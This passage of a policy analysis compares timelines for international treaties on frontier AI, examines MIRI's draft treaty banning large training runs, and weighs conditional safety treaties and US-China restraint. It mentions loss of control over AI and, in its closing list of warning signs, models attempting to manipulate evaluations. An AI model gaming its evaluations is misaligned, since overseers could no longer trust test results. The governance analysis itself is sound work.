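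| Consensus | Autonomous weapons talks, since 2014 | No treaty after 151 | None | None |
| Bilateral | SALT I, 1972 | 30 | 4 | 35 |
| Bilateral | New START, 2010 | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Three powers, then others | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 57 | 2 | 59 |
| Two powers, then others | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 34 | 21 | 55 |
| Framework | Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1985 | 38 | 42 | 80 |
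| Protocol to a framework | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Framework | UN climate convention, 1992 | 15 | 22 | 38 |
| Framework | Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | 25 | Not in force after 16 (September 2025) | None yet |
| Post-crisis | Nuclear accident notification convention, 1986 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Post-crisis | Nuclear accident assistance convention, 1986 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Post-crisis | Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | 41 | Not yet open for signature when adopted | None yet |

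Bilateral agreements can enter into force quickly because only two governments have to ratify them. In the fast-track processes, ratification took longer than the talks, and for the nuclear ban it took about seven times as long. Drafters can shorten this stage by requiring fewer ratifications, but this would help little if the United States and China still had to ratify the treaty before it took effect.

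The completed rows make treaty negotiations look faster than they are, because failed talks have no adoption date to count. Negotiators worked on an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. An average of negotiation times for completed treaties would leave out those six years, as well as the autonomous weapons talks.

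Counting from the start of talks also understates the work behind some treaties. Several years of preparation preceded the nuclear ban talks, and New START replaced an older treaty whose inspections both sides already knew. Negotiators working on frontier AI would have to do much more of the groundwork during the talks.

### A forecast from 2023

Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, forecast in 2023 how long a demanding agreement between the United States and China would take. The agreement would prohibit training runs that seemed likely to produce powerful AI with dangerous goals, provide for data centre inspections and on-chip logs, and block exports of AI chips to countries outside it.

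Guest estimated about four years from the moment policymakers and the public in both countries became seriously alarmed to a signed agreement, with a 90 percent interval of two to eight years. He started from five groups of past agreements and gave each a weight:

- bilateral nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow, with a mean of 3.4 years and a weight of 10 percent;
- the first agreements on major categories of nuclear weapons, including SALT I and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (3.9 years, 20 percent);
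- the inspection agreements that richer members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty made with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) (9.4 years, 20 percent);
- multilateral agreements since 1945 (2.9 years, 20 percent);
- multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power had proposed (3.2 years, 30 percent).

The weighted average is 0.34 + 0.78 + 1.88 + 0.58 + 0.96, or about 4.5 years. Without the inspection agreements, it would be 3.3 years. These agreements are hard to compare with the other groups because Guest counted from the date a country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the date its inspection agreement entered into force, whereas the other groups stop at signature. But they are the group most directly concerned with inspection, so leaving them out would probably make the forecast too optimistic.

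Guest then adjusted the average by judgement. He mainly expected frightened leaders to negotiate faster than their predecessors, although they might stall while they learned which safety measures worked. He thought language models could speed up talks by suggesting compromises, and that preparatory work would help a little. He also saw reasons for talks to take longer, since he considered AI somewhat harder to verify than nuclear weapons and international agreements had become rarer since the Cold War. Finally, he allowed a few months between the alarm and the start of talks.

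The four-year estimate applies only if both governments negotiate seriously and eventually succeed. Guest put the chance of serious negotiations at about 40 percent, even if both countries were alarmed and advocates pushed hard. He multiplied a 60 percent chance that the United States and its allies would agree on what to seek by a 70 percent chance that talks with China would follow. He found no good data on how often governments conclude the agreements they propose, so his forecast has the same selection problem as the table. Some agreements also appear in more than one of his groups, which makes the historical spread look narrower than it is.

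A follow-up forecast adopted Guest's estimate of four years. Its author had first guessed one to two years, assuming the details would be left until after an agreement in principle. The author gave a 60 percent chance that policymakers would be alarmed enough by 2026. Whether they are is debatable, but neither government has proposed limiting training, so Guest's four years have probably not begun. Guest also made his forecast before the first AI safety summit, when neither government had shown what it would accept in AI talks.

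### Why signatures don't always become ratifications

A government can also sign a treaty and then never ratify it. *Signed but Not Sealed*, by Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, uses a database of 128 arms control agreements at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre to count the states that had signed each agreement without ratifying it. These counts don't show how long ratification took.

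They found large gaps between signature and ratification in only a handful of agreements. In the database, the gap was 28 percent for the nuclear ban, 27 percent for the Outer Space Treaty and 25 percent for the Arms Trade Treaty, which 33 states had signed but not ratified. The newer UN figures they cite are lower, with 25 signatories yet to ratify the Arms Trade Treaty and 21 of 95 yet to ratify the nuclear ban.

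Treaty design did not seem to explain the gap. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between the gap and the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of compliance and dispute procedures, or whether an agreement was bilateral or multilateral. If anything, agreements with more verification mechanisms had slightly smaller gaps.

This is mildly encouraging for a frontier AI treaty with inspectors, but the evidence is thin. The number of mechanisms is a poor measure of how intrusive they are. Governments that dislike inspections may also refuse to sign, in which case the gap doesn't include them. The researchers also warn that companies, unlike armies, can move to countries with looser rules.

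They attribute the gap mostly to domestic politics, although they base this on earlier research and individual cases, not on their data. The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, and in 2019 Trump renounced the American signature on the Arms Trade Treaty, which the United States had never ratified. They think delays in China come more from strategic calculation and from bargaining between the foreign ministry, the armed forces and other agencies.

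The longer ratification takes, the more likely a new government will have to decide whether to ratify. This could easily happen with an AI treaty. If Trump signed one in late 2028 and the Senate had not approved it by the end of his term in January 2029, his successor could abandon it.

### What a crisis can speed up

Governments can move much faster after a disaster. The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. On 21 May the IAEA's board decided to convene experts, and between 21 July and 15 August experts from 62 states drafted two conventions in Vienna, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's member states adopted both at a special session on 26 September, five months after the accident.

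One convention sets up a system for warning other countries about accidents that could send dangerous radioactive material across borders, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. The other deals with emergency assistance. The notification convention needed the consent of only three states to enter into force. Three consented on the day it opened for signature, and it became binding thirty days later, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

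The Los Angeles Times (1986) described the agreements as "hurriedly drafted after the accident", but the experts could build on guidelines the IAEA had developed in 1983 and 1984. These covered emergency assistance and the exchange of information about radioactive releases that cross borders. Chernobyl gave governments a reason to negotiate treaties on these subjects.

The duties were also light. The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* lets a state that receives a request decide whether it can help and on what terms. Neither convention limited how countries built or ran their reactors. States adopted a convention on the safety of nuclear power plants only in 1994, eight years after the accident. By this precedent, an AI disaster could within months produce a duty to report incidents, while a cap on training might still take years.

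Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, think that a crisis may be the only way to make rapid progress on global AI rules. Writing for Chatham House, a London policy institute, they compare three earlier crises:

- After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments created the Financial Stability Board, and regulators agreed on the Basel III rules for banks. Central banks and finance ministries already had the authority and expertise to act.
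- In 2017 the WannaCry malicious software infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but few international rules followed because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure.
- The COVID-19 pandemic killed millions of people but led to little lasting international machinery. Governments disputed its origin and blamed one another, and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything.

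From these cases they conclude that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules if the harm is undeniable and affects all the major powers, and if the crisis occurs in a field where people trust technical experts and institutions for coordination already exist.

These conditions are plausible, but they rest on three cases, and only the financial crisis led to strong international coordination. Even that coordination produced Basel III, a set of standards that each country has to put into its own law, rather than a treaty. The pandemic also hit all the major powers, but the shared harm was not enough to make them cooperate.

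An AI accident would probably have an identifiable developer in one of two rival countries, which would give the other country someone to blame. In that respect, it would more likely resemble the pandemic than the banking crisis. The Hugging Face break-in involved only American companies, so it gave Beijing little reason to feel equally exposed. A failure that spread through banks in both countries would come closer to the conditions of 2008.

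Chesterman (2026) writes more bluntly in *Architecture Without an Architect* that major change in global institutions requires crisis. He cites the League of Nations and the United Nations, which followed the world wars, and the IAEA, which followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But the IAEA was not founded until 1957, twelve years after the bombings, so a new institution may need a crisis and still take years to create.

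His example of swift action is the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. Governments negotiated it in about nine months, but they had already spent more than three years on its parent treaty, the Vienna Convention. His counterexample is climate change, where scientists broadly agree on the problem but governments still struggle to act. AI looks even less promising to him, because it moves fast, experts disagree about it, and governments are less willing to coordinate.

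Political attention also fades. Chesterman recalls that the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England launched safety institutes on several continents. Within two years, Britain and the United States had renamed theirs, and the next big summit promoted "AI Action" instead of safety. If alarm after an accident faded as quickly, only the fastest negotiations in the table would finish in time.

### What governments would need to draft beforehand

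Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend "off-the-shelf" treaties that governments could adopt when a crisis made them politically possible. Before then, states would settle the scope, the main duties, the technical and legal language, and the general approach to compliance. They would write the text in modules so they could use only the parts that suited the crisis, and existing bodies would enforce it where possible.

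One model for an AI treaty is the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigeration. The United States had led work on a full draft years before enough governments were ready to accept it. The amendment had one big advantage over an AI treaty because it was added to a treaty that already had members, meetings and procedures for carrying it out.

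The study proposes leaving disputes over enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty until governments are ready to approve the text. This makes drafting easier, but those disputes are the most likely to delay a cap on training, as inspection delayed the test ban. Even if the United States and China had drafted everything except the inspection chapter before a crisis, they would still have to negotiate the slowest part.

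Some supporters of an AI treaty think a shared aim matters more than a finished draft. The pandemic talks are evidence for this view. Governments agreed in 2021 that they wanted a treaty but disagreed about what it should achieve, and they took more than three years to produce an agreement with few firm commitments. Technical preparation still matters, though. The experts who met after Chernobyl had both a narrow aim and earlier guidelines to work from.

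For frontier AI, the most useful drafts to prepare now are probably a short notification convention and a separate text on inspections. Governments could adopt the notification convention soon after an accident, even if they still disagreed about limiting training. The inspection text would take longer to write but would save more time if Washington and Beijing later decided they wanted a cap.

### Starting in December 2026

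Suppose that governments opened several sets of treaty talks on frontier AI in December 2026, and that each moved at the pace of a precedent. Adding the durations gives these dates:

| Route | Precedent | Text agreed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-track | Mine Ban Treaty | November 2027 | May 2029 |
| Fast-track | Nuclear ban | June 2027 | January 2031 |
| Consensus forum | Chemical Weapons Convention | June 2039 | January 2044 |
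| United States and China only | SALT I | June 2029 | November 2029 |
| US-China draft, then other countries | Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 2029 | July 2031 |
| Framework convention alone | UN climate convention | March 2028 | February 2030 |
| Framework convention, then a protocol with limits | Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol | August 2032 | November 2033 |
| Notification after an accident in December 2026 | Early Notification Convention | May 2027 | June 2027 |

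The last row counts from the accident, so it includes the time governments took to convene the experts. If both countries became alarmed in December 2026, Guest's forecast would put the signature in December 2030, with an interval from December 2028 to December 2034. He gave about a 70 percent chance that, within six months of signature, the agreement would be in force or governments would be mostly following it informally.

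The treaties that could take effect soonest would restrict frontier AI least. A fast-track treaty could be in force by May 2029, but probably without the United States and China. A notification convention could include both countries while leaving them free to train whatever they liked. A bilateral treaty that moved at New START's pace would be in force by September 2028, but New START's negotiators had decades of arms control to build on. SALT I is a better guide to a first agreement limiting AI, although its negotiators could use satellites to verify compliance.

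AI systems would change a great deal over these periods. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the length of task models can complete with 50 percent success had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. The UK's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of a little over four months for tasks that models complete with 80 percent success.

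A treaty that moved at the landmine ban's pace would enter into force in May 2029. If the length of tasks AI systems can manage doubles every four months, it would grow about 150-fold between December 2026 and that date. A starting length of 16 hours would become about 2,400 hours, which is more than a working year. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it would grow about 18-fold, to about seven weeks of a person's work.

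These numbers are only an illustration, since the trend may not continue. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its test suite has too few long tasks. Most of the tasks involve software and have clear success criteria, so the results may not carry over to messier work. A model that succeeds half the time is also far from dependable. Most importantly, task length does not measure danger, and nobody knows what task length would mean a treaty had come too late.

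Governments could reduce the risks that delay creates by restraining AI development while they negotiate. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons soon after their talks opened in 1958, and none tested again until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. They did this without a treaty, so any of them could resume at will. Guest also thought that countries might apply parts of an AI agreement during the talks to show good faith. A mutual pause on the largest training runs could start within weeks of a political decision, but the United States and China would have to trust each other before they had agreed on inspections.

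## Treaties that cap or prohibit frontier training

Several researchers have drafted treaties that would stop frontier training altogether. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published in November 2025 by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It has fifteen articles with commentary. Scher and colleagues think developers are on course to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe, and they want a halt that could last decades.

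### The MIRI draft

Article I obliges each party not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone under its jurisdiction from doing so. Because nobody knows how much more progress would produce it, parties must also stop activities that "materially advance" towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. A government that broke a limit could not easily excuse itself by arguing that the model was harmless.

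Articles II and IV set the limits on training:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone can train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval before starting, and inspectors can monitor the run.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, parties must ban training.
- For post-training, the ban starts at 10²³ FLOP.

The lower limit on post-training mainly concerns models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, many of which anyone can download. Governments can't recall downloaded copies, but they can forbid large changes to them. The draft treats any further training of an older model as post-training, so a developer could not spend another 9 × 10²³ FLOP on one. The draft does not specify whether several post-training runs on the same model count together toward the limit, so negotiators would have to settle that.

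Before a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the government responsible must report the training code, the data and the expected compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be on site and approve the run in writing, so an American company would need a Chinese official's approval to train a mid-sized model. The run may use only techniques on an approved list. Self-driving vehicles, medical technology and some other uses can get exemptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

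Article III puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its only initial members. The council acts by consensus, and either member can veto a decision of the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that runs the system from day to day. The agency's director-general can change the thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The thresholds can therefore change without amending the treaty, which is hard to do, but a lower threshold lasts only if both governments support it.

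The consensus rule is a more serious problem for inspections, because the council must agree before inspectors can visit a suspicious site at short notice. China could therefore veto a visit to a site in China. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an accused state no such veto.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is another version of the text, published on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft's council has fifteen seats, including five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and a majority can order an inspection. This would make inspections harder for an accused government to block, but Washington and Beijing would also find the arrangement harder to accept.

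Article V requires each party to put every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days after entry into force to find and register these clusters and would then have to update the register every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips but might have to move them and use them remotely. Chips in separate buildings count as one cluster if they work on the same job or if the links between them are fast enough. A broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction.

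Articles VI and VII extend the tracking to chip factories and let inspectors check what registered chips are doing. States outside the agreement could not normally buy AI chips, which would give them a reason to join. Articles VIII and IX restrict research. The last six articles cover intelligence sharing and inspections, disputes, action against violators, tests of new models, amendments and withdrawal.

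### What sixteen chips could train

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. At 40 percent utilisation, 16 of them perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and would reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take a hundred times as long, about five years. Scher and colleagues assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation, which shortens these times to about a week and about two years.

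The cluster limit supports the training ban fairly well. Someone with 16 unregistered chips could pass 10²² FLOP within weeks, perhaps unnoticed, but would need years to pass 10²⁴.

The registration threshold fits the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP less well. Sixteen chips would reach that limit in about six months at 40 percent utilisation, or in ten weeks on MIRI's assumptions. A patient group could download a powerful model and exceed the limit while modifying it, using hardware it never had to register.

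The draft also depends on governments finding the larger clusters. At 40 percent utilisation, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, and one of 10,000 could do it in three. Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 chips as a compromise, because very few individuals own that many and a lower limit would be even harder to enforce. But universities would notice the limit. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares 16 H100s to a well-funded university lab's cluster.

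The ban would start at 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the compute of the largest existing models. Scher and colleagues describe this threshold as slightly below what developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, and give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But DeepSeek-V3 took unusually little compute to train. By MIRI's own count, about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the threshold, by 2025. The first was OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out in 2023.

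Scher and colleagues set the limit low partly because nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, and partly because they expected training methods to improve before any agreement took effect. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, methods would have become about 60 times more efficient between GPT-4's release and December 2026, so a new model trained at the limit could well be better than GPT-4. But it would probably be much weaker than the models people already use, and developers could not lawfully train general-purpose successors to those models.

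### How other drafts set the numbers

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would also ban developing models above 10²⁴ FLOP, but it extends the ban to possessing and using them. Governments would have to switch off every existing model above that threshold, whereas under MIRI's draft, people could keep using them.

Miotti's text would enter into force once any two states had ratified it, even if neither was the United States or China. Parties would then negotiate an agency to enforce the ban. The text also counts only 32-bit operations. Developers do much of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit formats, so they could argue that most of their compute did not count. MIRI's draft avoids this problem by counting operations in whatever format a developer uses.

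Other proposals allow much larger runs. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues for global limits, and *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) sets much higher limits than Miotti's 2023 draft. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "pause button" for training above a compute threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten compiled the figures in this table, except those for Miotti's 2023 draft, in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026).

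| Draft | Total compute: ban above | Total compute: licence or monitoring above | Speed: ban above | Speed: licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | None | None |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None | None |
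| MIRI, 2025 | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for post-training) | 10²² FLOP | None | 16 H100s, about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s |

Koopmanschap and Barten list the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold from Al Ramiah and colleagues as a ban, but this figure is less firm than the others. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it as an initial ceiling that regulatory proposals often cite, and say that crossing it would trigger closer scrutiny.

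Total compute is the number of operations a training run uses, and FLOP per second is the rate at which the hardware can perform them. A cluster with a peak speed of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 10,000 H100s, would need eight years at 40 percent utilisation to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. If *A Narrow Path*'s speed limit applied to whole clusters, developers would rarely get near its limit on total compute.

Aguirre wants to limit both training and inference, the running of finished models. A limit on computing speed suits inference because a model in daily use has no natural end point at which to add up its operations.

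The training compute limits in these drafts differ by a factor of a thousand, so the drafts amount to different policies. Developers had passed MIRI's limit by 2023, and a treaty at that level would force them to train much smaller models than before. Companies could more easily accept a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, but it would not prevent a dangerous model if 10²⁶ FLOP were enough to train one.

### Better algorithms and limits on research

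Better training methods would make any of these limits less effective. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, then in a little over four years a 10²⁴ FLOP run will match one of today's 10²⁶ FLOP runs. To give the same protection, MIRI's limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it is possible. Progress can also be sudden. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary compute about sevenfold.

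One solution is to keep lowering the threshold. Miotti's draft has the parties review the threshold at least once a year. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest letting an expert panel lower it whenever a new model matches an older one's performance with less compute. Lowering the threshold works only while forbidden runs still need large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden facilities is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as the threshold falls.

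MIRI's draft tries to slow the algorithms themselves. Article VIII restricts research on four subjects:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- ways of training across many sites outside monitored facilities, or of evading the thresholds;
- better manufacturing of AI chips;
- faster or more efficient AI chips.

The technical body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must prohibit. Parties could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Under Article IX, each party would need a domestic agency with power to punish violations. The technical body could track where researchers work, and American and Chinese officials could interview them.

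Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. But for the chip research in Article VIII, they estimate that the relevant hardware companies employ around a million people, though few of them design chips or manufacturing processes.

Scientists would have good reason to object. Researchers often can't know in advance whether an experiment will "significantly increase model capabilities", and the technical body could change which research is restricted while the work was under way. The draft exempts research on specific applications such as drug discovery, but a training method invented for drug discovery might work just as well for a chatbot. The limits on chip design would also keep data centres using more electricity than necessary.

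In the United States, a ban on publishing would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Scher and colleagues point to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which restricts information about nuclear weapons from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is constitutional. It might have done so in 1979, but the government dropped its case to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The act shows that Congress was once willing to pass such a law, but not that a court would uphold one for AI.

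Scientists have sometimes accepted limits voluntarily. At Asilomar in California in 1975, they agreed on guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms that ruled out some especially dangerous experiments. But they wrote those guidelines themselves and left most of their field open, whereas MIRI's draft would prohibit the main work of the people it regulates.

The research limits are probably the hardest part of the draft to get through a legislature, but they might also make the treaty last. A treaty that capped compute without limiting research could still be useful for a few years, but it would be a poor way to secure the decades MIRI wants.

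### Whether compute measures the danger

The amount of compute used to train a model does not show what the model can do. Two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in ability, and a small model specialised in designing pathogens could be more dangerous than a large chatbot.

Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that compute is an indirect measure, but they prefer it to tests of dangerous abilities, which miss failures that nobody thought to look for. Tests of a finished model also come too late to prevent its creation, and by then someone could steal or release it. A developer can estimate the compute of a run before it begins, which makes compute a practical trigger for a ban on training.

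A cap on training compute works less well for abilities that models gain after training. Since OpenAI released its "o-series" models, developers have increasingly improved results by letting a model do more computation on each question. MIRI's draft puts no compute limit on inference. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to substantially advance progress toward superintelligence. If the length of tasks that models can complete has doubled every four months since then, models can now complete tasks about sixteen times as long. That judgment needs checking again, because if it no longer holds, a treaty might also have to police what models are used for, which would be more intrusive and harder to verify.

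### What a halt would cost

A halt would delay any benefits that better models could bring to medicine, science and the economy. Under MIRI's draft, people could keep using existing models, and developers could build narrow ones for tasks such as diagnosis. Scher and colleagues still concede that the agreement would mean forgoing useful capabilities, hurting industry and financial markets, and giving up the American lead. The United States would keep its existing models but could no longer use its larger stock of chips to train better ones.

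They think this is worth it because even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey of people at top AI conferences, in which 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. Most respondents gave a lower figure, and all the figures were guesses about something that has never happened.

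Much of the dispute over treaties that prohibit frontier training is about how large the risk is. Someone who thinks the risk is one in ten thousand, and who expects better AI to cure major diseases, would reasonably reject such a treaty.

People who agree about the risk can still disagree about how long a pause should last. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt it would be long enough. Some developers hope to use AI to automate safety research, which might let a shorter pause succeed. Scher and colleagues reply that an AI good enough to solve the safety problem might already be too dangerous to trust. This worry is plausible, but they offer no evidence that people would solve the problem sooner without more capable AI.

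An authoritarian government could also misuse the treaty, which would give it a register of large computers and a reason to track researchers. Scher and colleagues think the current course is worse, because control of superintelligence might end up with one to ten people at a private company. This comparison depends on superintelligence being fairly close. If it is many decades away, governments would accept the surveillance long before they got the benefit.

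### Who supports prohibition and who opposes it

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. The statement is limited evidence of support for MIRI's draft, because a signatory could want superintelligence banned and still oppose limits on research or a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP.

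Other supporters include the US House member Yassamin Ansari and the campaign group PauseAI. Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI co-wrote the "pause button" proposal. But Trump opposes any slowdown, and no government with leading AI developers supports a ban on frontier training.

Several company leaders have warned that AI could cause a catastrophe but have continued to develop it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. Scher and colleagues think such companies find it hard to stop because each expects its rivals to continue if it does.

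People with similar fears about AI can support different policies. Yoshua Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent in 2023, and later co-wrote the plan for several countries to develop advanced AI together. He evidently sees a case for building such systems under joint control, whereas MIRI thinks no one should build superintelligence yet.

MIRI does not expect governments to adopt its draft in one step. It suggests that the United States and China first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and start tracking chips within their own borders. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials, share information about their most capable systems and notify each other of major training runs. They would negotiate limits only after taking these steps.

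## Treaties that allow frontier AI under conditions

Governments that reject a ban on frontier training might still accept a conditional treaty, which lets developers keep building more capable models as long as each one meets agreed conditions. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above a compute threshold, but a conditional treaty uses the threshold only to decide which models need to be checked against those conditions.

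The checks begin when a developer plans a training run above the threshold. Evaluators then test the model, or the developer submits a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks stay below a set level). An authority uses the test results or safety case to decide whether the developer may continue, must change the model or its safeguards, or must stop.

The idea started as advice to companies in October 2023, when the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* suggested that developers set risk thresholds in advance and be prepared to pause if their safeguards weren't ready. A treaty would make governments answerable to each other for whether developers paused.

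### The conditional AI safety treaty

The most developed proposal comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch campaign group that first proposed it in *Time* in 2024. Scholefield and colleagues set out its provisions a year later. The treaty would ideally cover public and private developers, and civilian and military models. They think the United States and China would need to join for it to be effective.

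National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the compute threshold. The exact number matters less than in a treaty that bans training, because a threshold set too low would cause unnecessary audits but would not stop harmless models. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, uses 10²⁶ FLOP as the point at which developers should report training runs and submit to independent tests.

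Above the threshold, a developer would face audits of its model, its security, and its risk management. The institutes or other public bodies would test the model with access to at least some of its inner workings. This access could extend as far as the weights, which are the model's learned parameters, and permission to train it further. The tests would take place during development, at intervals the institutes approved, so they could catch a problem before the model was finished. Accredited private firms could audit security and risk management, much as nuclear inspectors review documents and interview staff about safety.

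A pause would follow if an institute determined that the model posed an unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use. Scholefield and colleagues do not define "unacceptable". They suggest that developers could be required to prove that risks stay below numerical limits, and cite the US nuclear regulator's goal that a reactor core should suffer damage less than once in 10,000 years. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often core damage will occur from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable data on loss of control over AI.

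The proposal also leaves open what happens when an institute is unsure. It states that institutes "should be convinced" that a model is safe enough, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the next sentence states that development pauses if they determine that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institute. Because current tests are immature, many results would not establish either conclusion, so the treaty's drafters would have to decide who bears the burden of proof.

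The institutes would have considerable power over audits but would depend on governments to enforce a pause. The paper's abstract gives the institutes authority to pause development, but its list of provisions makes the states responsible for enforcement. An institute would also have to tell its own government that a valuable national project was too dangerous. The American institute, CAISI, did not look ready for that in June 2026. A former White House official wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that senior officials had fired its new head within days and that its staff were reportedly under a stop-work order.

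Governments would also have to trust each other's institutes. Security rules may prevent an institute from fully examining models developed abroad, so Scholefield and colleagues expect the institutes to recognise each other's results. The United States would then have to accept a Chinese institute's evaluation of a Chinese model. MIRI's draft avoids this by putting inspectors from both countries on site, but either government would find that harder to accept.

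### Restraint between rivals

Two articles by Craig Martin and Michael Kelly in the online journal *Just Security* argue for accepting conditions on frontier AI development. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both the United States and China.

An example with invented numbers shows when that would be true. Suppose each government values mutual restraint at 3, a mutual race at 0, racing alone at 2, and restraining itself alone at −5. If a government thinks the other will comply with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 8*p* − 5 from restraint and 2*p* from racing. Restraint is better only if *p* is above five sixths, or about 83 percent. If racing alone were worth 4, racing would be better even if the other side were certain to comply.

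The argument therefore depends on how much each government values a lead. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) stresses that AI could greatly amplify a state's power. A government that believes this and thinks it can control the technology may prefer racing alone to mutual restraint.

The second half of the model is about what makes restraint credible. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain both development and deployment in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. In the example, better verification would raise *p*, and penalties for cheating would reduce the gain from racing alone.

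Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who formerly led Israel's authority against money laundering, starts from the same problem. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks the two countries should negotiate when to brake rather than how fast AI should move. They would agree on early warning signs, and specified development steps would slow or pause if those signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up. Her possible signs include:

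- rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does on its own;
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate evaluations;
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities;
- unusual increases in computing use;
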